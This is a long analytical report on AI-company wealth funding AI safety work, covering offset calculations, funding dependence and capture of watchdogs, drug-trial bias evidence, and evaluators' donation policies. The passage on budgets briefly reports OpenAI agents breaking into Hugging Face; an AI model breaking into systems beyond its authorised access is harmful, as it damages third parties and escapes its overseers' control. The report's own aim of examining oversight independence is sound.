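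The benefit is much harder to estimate than it is for carbon. A forester can at least measure trees, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, let alone how far a $10,000 grant changes it. The baseline is also as easy to inflate as it is for a forest. An organisation that thinks disaster is very likely without its work will credit itself with a large reduction in risk, and its staff may sincerely believe the figure.

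A forest can burn down after the project developer has sold the carbon credits, and safety work can lose its value too. Tests of a model are of little use once the company replaces it, while the advances that made the model powerful usually carry over to its successor. A safety law may last longer, though a later government can repeal it.

When a carbon offset project protects one valley, loggers may move to the next. Critics of technical safety research raise a similar concern. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products. Some people in the field think it sped up the AI race considerably. Others reply that any technique that makes AI do what people want will also make it more useful. Campaigns can also displace harm if slowing down one company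 sends its customers to a less careful one.

Anthropic's matching scheme makes double counting easy. An employee could claim credit for both her own gift and the match, and the company could claim credit for both because it set up the scheme. They can't both use the whole amount to offset their own harm.

Only some of these problems matter to a charity. It has little reason to want a donation that pays for nothing new, or for research that mainly helps companies build stronger models. But it can do useful work without being able to measure the benefit precisely, and the work is just as useful whoever takes the credit. Measurement and credit matter to a donor who wants to claim that her donation offsets any harm she has profited from.

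### A price for using a chatbot

An online author who subscribes to Claude has tried to calculate an offset anyway. The question was how much a customer should give to AI safety for each dollar spent on a chatbot subscription, and the answer was $0.87. The calculation has four inputs:

- how much a dollar of revenue raises the company's valuation, which the author put at about $7, typical for a start-up in 2025, though investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue
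- how much of its valuation a company raises from investors and spends, taken to be between 5% and 20%
- what frontier AI companies would spend in 2026, taken to be $66 billion
- what it would cost to cancel all the harm these companies do, taken to be 10 to 100 times the $30 million to $100 million that the author thought the safety field was spending each year

The customer's donation for each dollar of revenue is the extra spending that dollar causes, divided by the industry's total spending and multiplied by the cost of cancelling all the harm. For example, a dollar of revenue might raise the valuation by $7 and spending by 10% of that, or $0.70. If the industry spends $66 billion in total and cancelling all the harm would cost $5 billion, the customer owes $0.70 × 5/66, or about 5 cents.

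That is close to the model's median of 6 cents. The average is much higher because of a small chance that the harm is very large. With Anthropic's multiple of 36, the top spending rate of 20% and a total cost of $10 billion, the donation comes to $1.09. The result depends heavily on the inputs, and the total cost is the least certain of them. The author admitted having no clue what it should be. The model also depends on the assumption that enough money would make AI safe, which the author called clearly false.

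Some of the other inputs look wrong. The author listed $63 billion raised by three companies in 2025, and assumed that those companies accounted for half the industry's spending and that the money would last 18 months. That works out at $84 billion a year, which would lower the answer by about a fifth. Correcting the figure for the safety field's funding could raise the answer by much more. Recent estimates are $1 billion or more, at least ten times the author's figure. If cancelling the harm takes 100 times what the field spends, the cost is at least $100 billion, and the 5 cents in the example becomes more than a dollar.

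The author decided to give an extra $240 a year to match their spending on Claude, though still undecided about whether offsetting makes sense. The model also omits the possibility that paying Anthropic does good because it is more careful than its rivals, in which case the right offset would be zero. A charity that receives the $240 doesn't have to settle these questions, because the gift is small and the donor has no influence over how the company behaves.

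### A pledge for AI company staff

A similar calculation for employees came up in August 2026, when an OpenAI employee proposed a pledge for people who do safety work at AI companies. They would promise not to work on making AI more capable, to take on a project only if they thought it did more good than harm, and to stay in touch with outside critics. Another participant in the discussion suggested that staff instead pledge to donate part of their pay to safety causes to offset the harm they do, and asked what share would be enough, offering possibilities from 1% to 200%.

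One person guessed that offsetting the harm would require giving about 100% on average, with wide variation. They estimated that a unit of safety work does 20 times as much good as a unit of work on more capable AI does harm, so giving 5% would be enough if money bought safety work as easily as it buys AI development. Their guess was higher because good safety work is hard to buy.

The participant who suggested the giving pledge favoured 10%, arguing that about 1,000 times as much was spent on AI capabilities as on safety and that a universal pledge could bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. The ratio would fall that far only if the companies spent all their money on pay. If pay were a tenth of their spending, a 10% pledge would be worth 1% of the total, and the ratio would be about 100 to 1. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence for any of these figures.

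Others rejected the whole idea. One wrote that nobody can offset creating something that ends the world. A donation couldn't compensate anyone for such a catastrophe, since nobody would be left, but an employee's donation might still lower the risk by as much as her work raises it. She can't know how large either effect is, though, and if she has underestimated the harm, she can't make up the difference afterwards.

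Another critic compared offsetting AI work to letting people pay to offset murder, and thought that this kind of economic reasoning helps people escape their obligations. The participant who wanted the giving pledge replied that very few people currently regard working on AI capabilities as anything like murder. This describes public opinion fairly, but Gladden's opponents could also have said that very few people regarded Rockefeller's business methods that way.

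A more practical objection was that donors would give to the wrong places. Someone who joins an AI company because she believes in technical safety research will probably donate to it too. If she is wrong about it, her job and her donations both fail, even though that is when an offset should do the most good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that her work does 10 units of good if her theory is right and 10 units of harm if it is wrong. A gift to a laboratory that shares her theory adds 5 units of good if she is right and 5 of harm if she is wrong, bringing the possible harm to 15 units. A gift to a group trying to slow the companies down might do nothing if she is right and 10 units of good if she is wrong, which would offset the harm from her work.

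By this reasoning, the best recipients for an AI employee's offset are groups like PauseAI, which expect to receive the least of this money, and a laboratory whose research resembles the donor's own job is among the worst. The laboratory can still accept the gift if it thinks its work is valuable, but it should not let the donor think the gift hedges against her being wrong.

### The motive to keep earning

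The objection most relevant to recipients is about how donating affects the donor. An engineer who gives to causes she believes in has a good reason to want a high salary, and so to stay at the company and do what it asks. One participant suggested that staff who want to resist pressure from their employer should give nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity, so that the money becomes worthless to them. If they gave it to an organisation they admired, their pay would still influence them.

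For an engineer earning $1 million, this would mean forgoing up to $900,000 a year that could have paid for several safety researchers. That would be worthwhile only if money is likely to change what she does and her decisions at work matter a great deal. It also wouldn't remove every incentive because, as the Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith pointed out, the causes that staff care about are likely to receive far more from colleagues' shares than from the staff member's own.

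A charity can roughly estimate its part in this. Suppose an engineer offers it $500,000, and welcoming the gift makes her 5% more likely to spend another year at the company. If the harm from that year would equal the good done by $10 million of the charity's work, the expected harm equals the value of the gift. If the year would do less harm, the charity should accept. If she would happily give to another organisation instead, the charity can leave this harm out of the calculation.

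The concern is much weaker for a donor who has left the company, because she can no longer be tempted to stay. If she kept her shares, though, she still has a reason to want the company to prosper. Once she has given shares away irrevocably, their price affects only how much her chosen charities will receive.

### Investing in AI and giving away the gains

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has described his approach as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He doesn't say that his grants cancel the harm. His defence, which he gave in an online exchange with critics, is closer to the reformer's. He argued that leading AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had declined, perhaps at a higher valuation. Ordinary venture capitalists would not have spent their profits on AI safety.

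He added that he can give more when his net worth is higher, and that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly. AI shares should rise in value in that case. This gives them an advantage over property, for example, which might be worth no more when the danger is greatest.

People dispute whether Tallinn's investment made a difference. A critic argued that he and Moskovitz, who invested in the same first funding round, made it easier to found Anthropic, and that people worried about AI should have coordinated to prevent another such company from starting. Tallinn thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who shared its concerns helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. The critic later accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere.

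Tallinn accepted that he could fairly be criticised if people should choose as though setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. One investor can say that the company will get the money anyway, but if every worried investor says it, the company gets their money and their approval. Wei Dai gave more ordinary reasons for turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in its favour.

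Tallinn had also worried about signalling approval. Looking back, he said that a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better, though a difference might still become apparent. He has similar doubts about his grants. The evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives much of his money, often debate whether a project will do good or harm.

The practice also has a timing problem. Grants listed by the fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn said about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear there. But he called the difficulty of selling his shares a big constraint on his giving, and conceded that his approach doesn't work well if advanced AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's listing should make its shares easier to sell. But when a donor's stake is in a company that is still private, a charity might not receive the money until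 after the danger has arrived.

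## Whether watchdogs can depend on the people they watch

Funding dependence means relying on a source of money so heavily that it affects what an organisation studies, says or leaves unsaid. This can happen even if the donor earned the money honestly, the grants all do good and the donor asks for nothing in return. For example, an evaluator that depended on Jaan Tallinn's grants would be in a difficult position if it found that Anthropic's newest model was dangerous, because publishing the finding could hurt the company whose shares help to pay its staff.

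Dependence can do damage in four ways. Donors may favour organisations that suit them, and recipients may censor themselves. Donors and recipients may share so many friends and advisers that neither notices the assumptions they share. And a watchdog's budget may rise and fall with the price of AI shares.

### Donors choose congenial organisations

Donors can reshape a field without pressuring anyone in it or changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 organisations prefer to work with AI companies, 50 want governments to restrain the companies, and each has a budget of $1 million a year. New donors then add $100 million a year, giving 90% to the first group because they sincerely agree with it and the rest to the second. The first group now has $140 million and the second has $60 million, so the second group's share of the money has fallen from 50% to 30%.

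Transformer predicts that Anthropic's donors will favour technical alignment research, moderate AI governance proposals, and evaluations that feed into the company's safety policy. Karnofsky has argued for work that helps "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". A donor who agrees with him has an honest reason to prefer funding an evaluator to funding a campaign to pause AI development.

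Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, oversees this spending at the OpenAI Foundation as head of the team responsible for AI model safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's grantmakers.

But a funder's preferences can leave a group short of money even when the funder's wealth didn't come from AI. Most of Dustin Moskovitz's money came from Facebook. In January 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours listed work that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had recently stopped funding through Coefficient. The list included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and MIRI. If pause groups are still short of money after Anthropic's staff start giving, that alone won't show that AI money is the reason.

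### Recipients censor themselves

An evaluator that gets a quarter of its income from people at an AI company might find a serious flaw in that company's model. Its director might then ask for another round of checks, move the flaw from the summary to an appendix, and test a different company first the next year. She could give a respectable reason for each decision, and the donors may never learn of them. Since nobody applied pressure, anyone looking for evidence of it would find none.

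When an evaluator demands extra checks before accusing a company, it may reflect good practice or deference to donors. One way to tell is to see whether the evaluator demands the same checks before publishing results that please the company.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He advises donors and manages a small fund, and he acknowledges a conflict of interest in urging donors to spread their money around. He doesn't report what the organisations decided. Still, the question is natural for an organisation that could close if one funder withdrew. Todd estimated in 2025 that many AI safety groups received about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures.

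### Donors and recipients know each other

Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and once sat on OpenAI's board, has several ties to Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, and he shared a house with Dario Amodei while Dario was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company did not announce it.

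The overlap extends well beyond one family. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, has guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. A donor who wants a second opinion on a grant may well get it from a former colleague of the first evaluator.

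People who learned about AI risk from the same friends tend to find the same ideas obvious. An evaluator may neglect a danger because nobody she respects takes it seriously, and her donors won't correct her if they respect the same people. The press has similar ties. The magazine Asterisk, like Transformer, takes funding from Coefficient and discloses it.

Evaluators also benefit from these ties, because they need access to unreleased models and a company is more likely to give it to people it knows. Refusing donations would not cut the ties. An evaluator's staff would still have friends at the company, and some staff might still hope to work there.

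### Budgets follow AI share prices

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called in outside investigators, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Redwood depends on philanthropy. Its November 2025 grant came from Coefficient, whose money is mostly Facebook wealth, but much of the next wave of donations will come from shares in the companies that organisations like Redwood examine.

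TNW infers that if those shares fall, the budget for scrutiny will shrink "at the same moment the case for auditing it strengthens". To see why the budget would shrink, suppose a watchdog gets 60% of its income from people who give away a fixed fraction of their AI shares each year. If the shares lose half their value, the watchdog loses 30% of its budget.

Donors may also give a smaller fraction of their wealth when they feel poorer. Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year assumes that they give away 10% of $370 billion in assets. If the assets halved and donors gave 5%, the total would be about $9 billion a year. At a July 2026 discussion recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that her figures depend on "the valuations of two specific and potentially volatile companies".

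Whether the second half of TNW's inference holds depends on why the shares fall. If they fall because AI progress has stalled, the danger has probably receded too, and smaller watchdogs might be enough. This fits with Tallinn's point that AI shares pay best when AI is advancing fastest. But if they fall because a model has caused a disaster, or because a price war has led companies to skimp on testing, watchdogs will lose money just when they have the most work to do.

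A watchdog's report could also lower the company's share price, but this gives the watchdog little reason to keep quiet. Suppose an evaluator's entire $10 million budget rises and falls in proportion to Anthropic's share price, and a damning report lowers that price by 1%. Shareholders lose about $15 billion at the listing valuation, while the evaluator loses $100,000. The evaluator has much more to fear from donors who take the report personally.

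A charity that sells donated stock immediately and keeps enough cash to cover a year's costs would have time to look for other donors after a crash.

### From good intentions to capture

An online essay from 2026 links most of these mechanisms in a chain. The chain begins with effective altruists ranking AI safety among the most important causes, which drew some of them into AI companies. Several of those companies became enormously valuable and made their staff rich. The staff now donate through advisers and charities that the movement built, including to organisations that evaluate their employers.

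Nobody designed this loop. The author thinks it is best described as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the bodies that supervise it. The author also compares it to Moloch, Scott Alexander's name for traps in which competition drives everyone towards a result none of them wants, but thinks this fits less well because the donors and charities are cooperating.

The essay's main comparison is with medicine. If a drug company funds the institute that evaluates its drugs, the institute has a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because it is less able to report that a drug has failed. Courses for doctors favour the products of the companies that fund them, though the lecturers may believe everything they teach. The author adds that tobacco companies' research delayed agreement that smoking is harmful, through emphasis and framing as well as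 falsehoods.

AI safety may be more exposed than other causes because its results are hard to measure. A malaria charity can find out that it was wrong by counting nets and deaths, but donors to AI safety have to rely on experts, many of whom work for AI companies or for research groups close to effective altruism. Employees' views may also drift. Someone who joins Anthropic will gradually come to understand safety as her colleagues do, and she will experience this as learning. A reader suggested that hiring matters even more than drift, since the company attracts people who already share its outlook.

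The essay says its argument is weakest where it moves from many people funding what they believe in to that funding capturing the recipients. It answers that capture begins when the funding makes a recipient less able to produce findings that threaten the funder, even if no such finding ever comes up. That risk is real, but the definition is so broad that it could include a watchdog that publishes exactly what an independent one would. Showing that an organisation is captured therefore doesn't show how far its work is distorted.

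The essay concedes that governments are paying for more AI safety work, and that foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund the field. It also concedes that Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another, and that some may support groups close to PauseAI. Government money has limits, however. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the official AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

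The essay's author also didn't know what safeguards the big grantmakers have. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least yearly. The legal team can then require recusal, an independent reviewer, or disclosure to other approvers. These rules address the friendships that worry the author, though an independent reviewer may be hard to find in a field this small. The published summary doesn't limit how much of a grantee's budget may come from one fortune, and it doesn't cover donors who own shares in a company that the grantee examines.

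### Testing the predictions

The essay makes three predictions for the next five years, which its author calls directional hypotheses, not clean tests:

- Money from Anthropic shares will become the dominant source of funding for AI safety non-profits, at more than 40% of the total.
- Organisations whose published work recommends binding constraints on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's.
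- METR's budget will grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

The author would admit to being wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and watchdogs' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The essay's author had no baseline for the first prediction. The *AI safety funder bulletin* now provides a rough one. Its largest entries, many of them best guesses, are:

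| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Many large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | OpenAI shares |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not stated |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
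| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

With the smaller funders included, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though a few grants appear twice because some funders give to each other. Coefficient's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half.

The share of funding that comes from Anthropic shares is still some way below the 40% threshold. It would be about 30% for 2026 even if every dollar from funders other than Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation came from Anthropic shares, which is certainly false. But an extra $1.2 billion a year from Anthropic's people, on top of the 2026 total, would be 40% of the new total, and that is only about 1% of the co-founders' pledge at the offer price.

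A final answer will need better data. The bulletin lists grantmakers, so it leaves out employees' direct donations to charities, and it doesn't divide Longview's money by source. Moskovitz alone could decide the result, because if Coefficient's grants came to draw heavily on his former Anthropic stake, the field could pass 40% before Anthropic's employees had given much.

Testing the second prediction requires the budgets of individual organisations over several years and an agreed list of those that have recommended binding constraints. The bulletin's total more than triples in one year, so an organisation that doubled its budget would count as growing slowly. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because Coefficient was already declining to fund some of these groups.

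Slow growth at METR would be ambiguous too. METR turns down money from AI companies and from some of their people, so its budget could lag even if no donor penalised it for its findings. Such a lag would still show that independence reduces an evaluator's funding, which is part of the essay's argument, but it would not be evidence of bias in the evaluators that accepted the money.

The author's conditions for being proved wrong are harder to meet than they look. A watchdog can only recommend constraints, and a legislature may ignore an honest report, or the evidence may not justify any constraints. The first prediction could also fail without proving the author wrong, as it would if 30% of the field's money came from Anthropic's people and 30% from the OpenAI Foundation.

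### Evidence from drug trials

Researchers have measured how industry sponsorship is related to research outcomes in medicine, but not in AI safety. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The reviewers pooled the comparisons as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common in the industry-sponsored studies.

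| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the treatment's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

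If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, these figures imply that about 64 in every 100 industry-funded studies would. The result on harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Using standard quality checks, the reviewers found no difference between the industry's studies and others in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. The industry's studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from something these checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists possible sources, including the questions that sponsors choose to ask and the "spin" that authors put on their conclusions.

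Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. The review itself rates the evidence more cautiously, as moderate in quality for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Companies may also choose to sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of the gap without any distortion.

For an AI evaluator, the most worrying finding may be that industry studies were less likely to reach conclusions that matched their own data (the 0.83 figure). An evaluator could likewise run every test properly, publish all the results and then write a summary that makes the results sound better than they are. Outside experts who checked only its methods would miss this, and most officials and journalists read only the summary.

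The comparison with medicine is loose, though. A drug company often designs or runs the study it sponsors, and profits directly if the product looks good. An engineer who gives $20,000 to an evaluator doesn't write the test plan or see the draft. Gifts like hers probably have a smaller effect than the drug figures suggest. Those figures are a better guide to what might happen if a company paid for an evaluation of its own model.

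Estimates of funding bias from drug trials may be too low for AI safety organisations. A drug company pays for one trial at an institution that usually has other income, while a gift from an AI company's founder could pay for most of an evaluator's staff. Researchers can also repeat a drug trial elsewhere, but few outsiders can test an unreleased model.

### Donors who want their employer constrained

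Some people who own AI shares want governments to restrain the companies. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's published priorities for his fund include speed limits on AI development, off-switches, stricter liability laws and committees with the power to veto projects. Several of these could reduce the value of his Anthropic shares. He is an unusual investor, but his example shows that owning AI shares doesn't determine what someone will fund.

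Employees might also fund scrutiny that their executives would not, especially employees who disliked Anthropic's recent changes to its safety policy. There is little evidence of this so far. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters call AI safety champions. But Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs Bores and another of the four, so the employees were largely supporting the same side as their employer. Donations to a group that Anthropic opposed would be stronger evidence.

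### Many donors or one

A hundred small donors are safer for a watchdog than one large one, especially if they decide independently. If each provides 1% of the watchdog's income, a report that offends one of them puts only that 1% at risk. Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, about five will leave, and losing half of them at once is practically impossible. If they all react to the same event in the same way, there is a 5% chance that the watchdog loses all its income. The average loss is the same in both cases, but only the second could close the organisation.

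A hundred donors who work for one company are less independent of each other than their number suggests. They own the same shares, hear the same account of a hostile report and may use the same adviser. A mix of donors from rival companies would be better, since OpenAI's staff lose little when an evaluator criticises Anthropic. But staff at both companies would lose from a law that slowed the whole industry, so this mix protects an evaluator of models better than it protects a policy group.

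Lewars recommends building up perhaps a dozen large grantmakers to rival Coefficient, and suggests that Anthropic's co-founders could each set up a foundation. This would help an organisation that one grantmaker had misjudged, because it could apply to another. It would do much less for independence from Anthropic, since the co-founders' seven foundations would all hold Anthropic stock. Lewars also acknowledges the "unilateralist's curse": when several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs the support of only the most optimistic one.

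Mixed funding is already possible for some organisations. FAR.AI, a technical research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn's fund, a research centre at Georgetown University and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. An organisation with five funders can still rely heavily on one, so outsiders need to see how much each one gives.

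### Coefficient Giving and the older fortune

For many AI safety organisations, refusing AI-derived money would mean relying more on Coefficient. Suppose a group has a budget of $10 million, of which Coefficient provides $8 million. If the group accepts another $4 million from Anthropic's staff, Coefficient's share falls from 80% to 57%. If it refuses, the share stays at 80% and the group still depends on a single programme officer. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists three grants from Coefficient in 2026 worth $26 million.

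In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving accepts much of this criticism. It concedes that it provides a large share of the field's money and asks other donors to correct its blind spots, such as its slowness to expand technical safety grants. It also reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source. For such a grantee, each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. Turning down $1 million from another donor could therefore cost the grantee about $2 million, which would double the gift in the break-even calculation.

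Coefficient offers an alternative to AI wealth only if it is independent of the AI companies. Smith told Berger that some people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", and Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and it shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation and worked on many of the same issues.

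Its accounts support him so far. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that just over $200 million of that came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. Even if Anthropic's people had given all of the $200 million, it would have been about a fifth of the total.

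That could change quickly. Berger said at Asterisk's event that he expected new donors to let established grantmakers direct well under half of their money. But even a tenth of the projected $40 billion a year would be $4 billion, twice what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. His answer also dealt more with Coefficient's interests than with its outlook. Coefficient, which Karnofsky co-founded, may agree with Anthropic about AI safety without any donor asking it to.

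An evaluator that refused money from people with a stake in frontier AI would have very few large funders left. Besides Moskovitz and Tallinn, it would have to rule out Eric Schmidt, who made his money at Google, whose parent company owns Google DeepMind. It could turn to governments, foundations such as MacArthur and small donors, but it would probably have to stay small for several years while evaluators that took the money hired the people it needed.

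## The rules AI safety organisations have adopted

Several AI safety organisations have said publicly whose money they take. METR has one of the stricter rules. It excludes donations from AI companies and their current staff, but not from investors, former staff or pooled funds.

### METR's ban on staff gifts

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" extend the ban to gifts that employees recommend through donor-advised funds.

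METR's rule used to be looser. In *FYI*, an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and employees supplied less than half of its funding. It explained that it had to compete with AI companies for researchers, and that their rapidly rising pay made this expensive. The old limit would have let the staff of a single company supply almost half of METR's funding.

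On its donation page, *Why donate?*, METR doesn't date the change or explain it separately, but says it keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy by relying on a wide range of independent donors. These donors include the Pew and Packard foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

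The ban doesn't seem to have left METR short of money. In September 2026, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* put METR's new funding commitments over the previous six months at $71 million. Protos doubles this to get an annual rate of $142 million, which is too high if some of the commitments cover several years. Still, a well-known evaluator can evidently refuse employees' money and grow. Refusing it would be harder for a new evaluator unknown to foundations, or for METR if it also refused investors' money.

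METR names many of its funders on its website but doesn't give amounts beside the names, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover funding and relationships with AI companies as well as unreleased models.

### Charging the companies

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against the people using them, accepts payment from AI companies for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should develop like established industries. It rejects fees that depend on the result. It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it removes anyone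 with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

METR does the reverse and doesn't accept compensation for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*. Both organisations want to protect their judgment, but from different pressures. An evaluator paid a fee for a defined piece of work owes nothing afterwards, whereas the recipient of a grant may feel grateful for years. But an evaluator that depends on fees needs the next contract. Apollo's rule stops a company from paying extra for a good result, but the company can still hire someone else after a bad one.

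An evaluator that earns its income equally from four clients would lose a quarter of it if one left over a hostile report. An unpaid evaluator would lose no revenue, but it might lose access to the company's models.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its ban on investment from companies it evaluates matters more now that it can sell shares. Apollo's published norms don't mention money from employees of the companies it evaluates, or from investors who own part of both Apollo and an AI company.

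Epoch AI also works with the companies. It developed a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and ran a small pilot for Anthropic. Epoch AI aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. Before agreeing to a project, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

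Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. The listed amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million, or 96%. These figures exclude smaller donations, a Schmidt Sciences grant listed without an amount, and income from contracts. Epoch AI names its larger contracts but not their prices, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of its income comes from OpenAI, even though that is where the conflict of interest is most direct.

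Epoch AI also invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It gives much the same reason as Tallinn, that it would have more money when its work matters most. But such a portfolio gives an organisation a financial stake in AI, whatever donations it accepts. Epoch AI publishes data on whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, and it has done work for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. If its figures moved share prices, they could also change the value of its own investments, though diversification should keep the effect small.

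### Accepting gifts from company staff

AVERI wants outsiders to audit AI companies and is helping to develop standards for those audits, but doesn't intend to carry them out. Its founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that, at its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years. Some of the money came from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage said they "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability.

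Employees who fund scrutiny of their own employer may well want it to be tough. AVERI also doesn't judge particular models, so donors can't hope for a more favourable verdict on one. But they could still gain from weaker standards. Brundage and more than 30 other experts have proposed four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing at Level 1 to a standard strict enough for international treaties at Level 4. A think tank worried about losing its donors might recommend Level 1 for a system that needed Level 3.

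"Non-executive" describes the donors AVERI had at its launch and does not commit it to refusing money from executives. AVERI also took money from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI and wants auditors to check that companies meet them. The insurer has a commercial interest in more auditing, which a rule covering only AI companies would miss.

PauseAI UK, which campaigns for an international agreement to pause AI development, accepts donations from people who may be doing the work it wants to stop. Its director, Joseph Miller, thinks it is at least plausible that some jobs at AI companies help the cause, and says it isn't obvious that safety work at Anthropic makes the problem worse. He adds that if people's motives are pure, he won't stop them from helping, whatever he thinks of them.

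PauseAI UK lets donors stay anonymous to the public but not to itself. Above £1,000, it asks for a name, an email address and a country of residence, and checks whether the donor is under sanctions, politically exposed or publicly notorious. Above £10,000, it also asks for:

- the donor's nationality and the name on the account that will make the payment
- where the money came from
- whether the donor is acting for someone else or for a foreign power
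- whether the donor will remain solvent after giving
- whether the donor has major financial interests in AI, not counting diversified holdings such as index funds

The board then decides whether to accept the gift. Its four members are long-standing supporters of the campaign, and only Miller has ever been paid to work on it.

PauseAI UK won't usually reject a donor for having a large stake in AI. It is more worried about a stake that gives the donor a reason to want a particular strategy, such as campaigning against Anthropic and leaving OpenAI alone. Its examples include an investor who is betting that AI shares will fall and would welcome a campaign for regulation, and one who is betting that they will rise and might want campaigners to exaggerate what AI can do. The board has to make sure that gifts from such donors carry no conditions, and PauseAI UK will return the money if a donor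 tries to influence its strategy.

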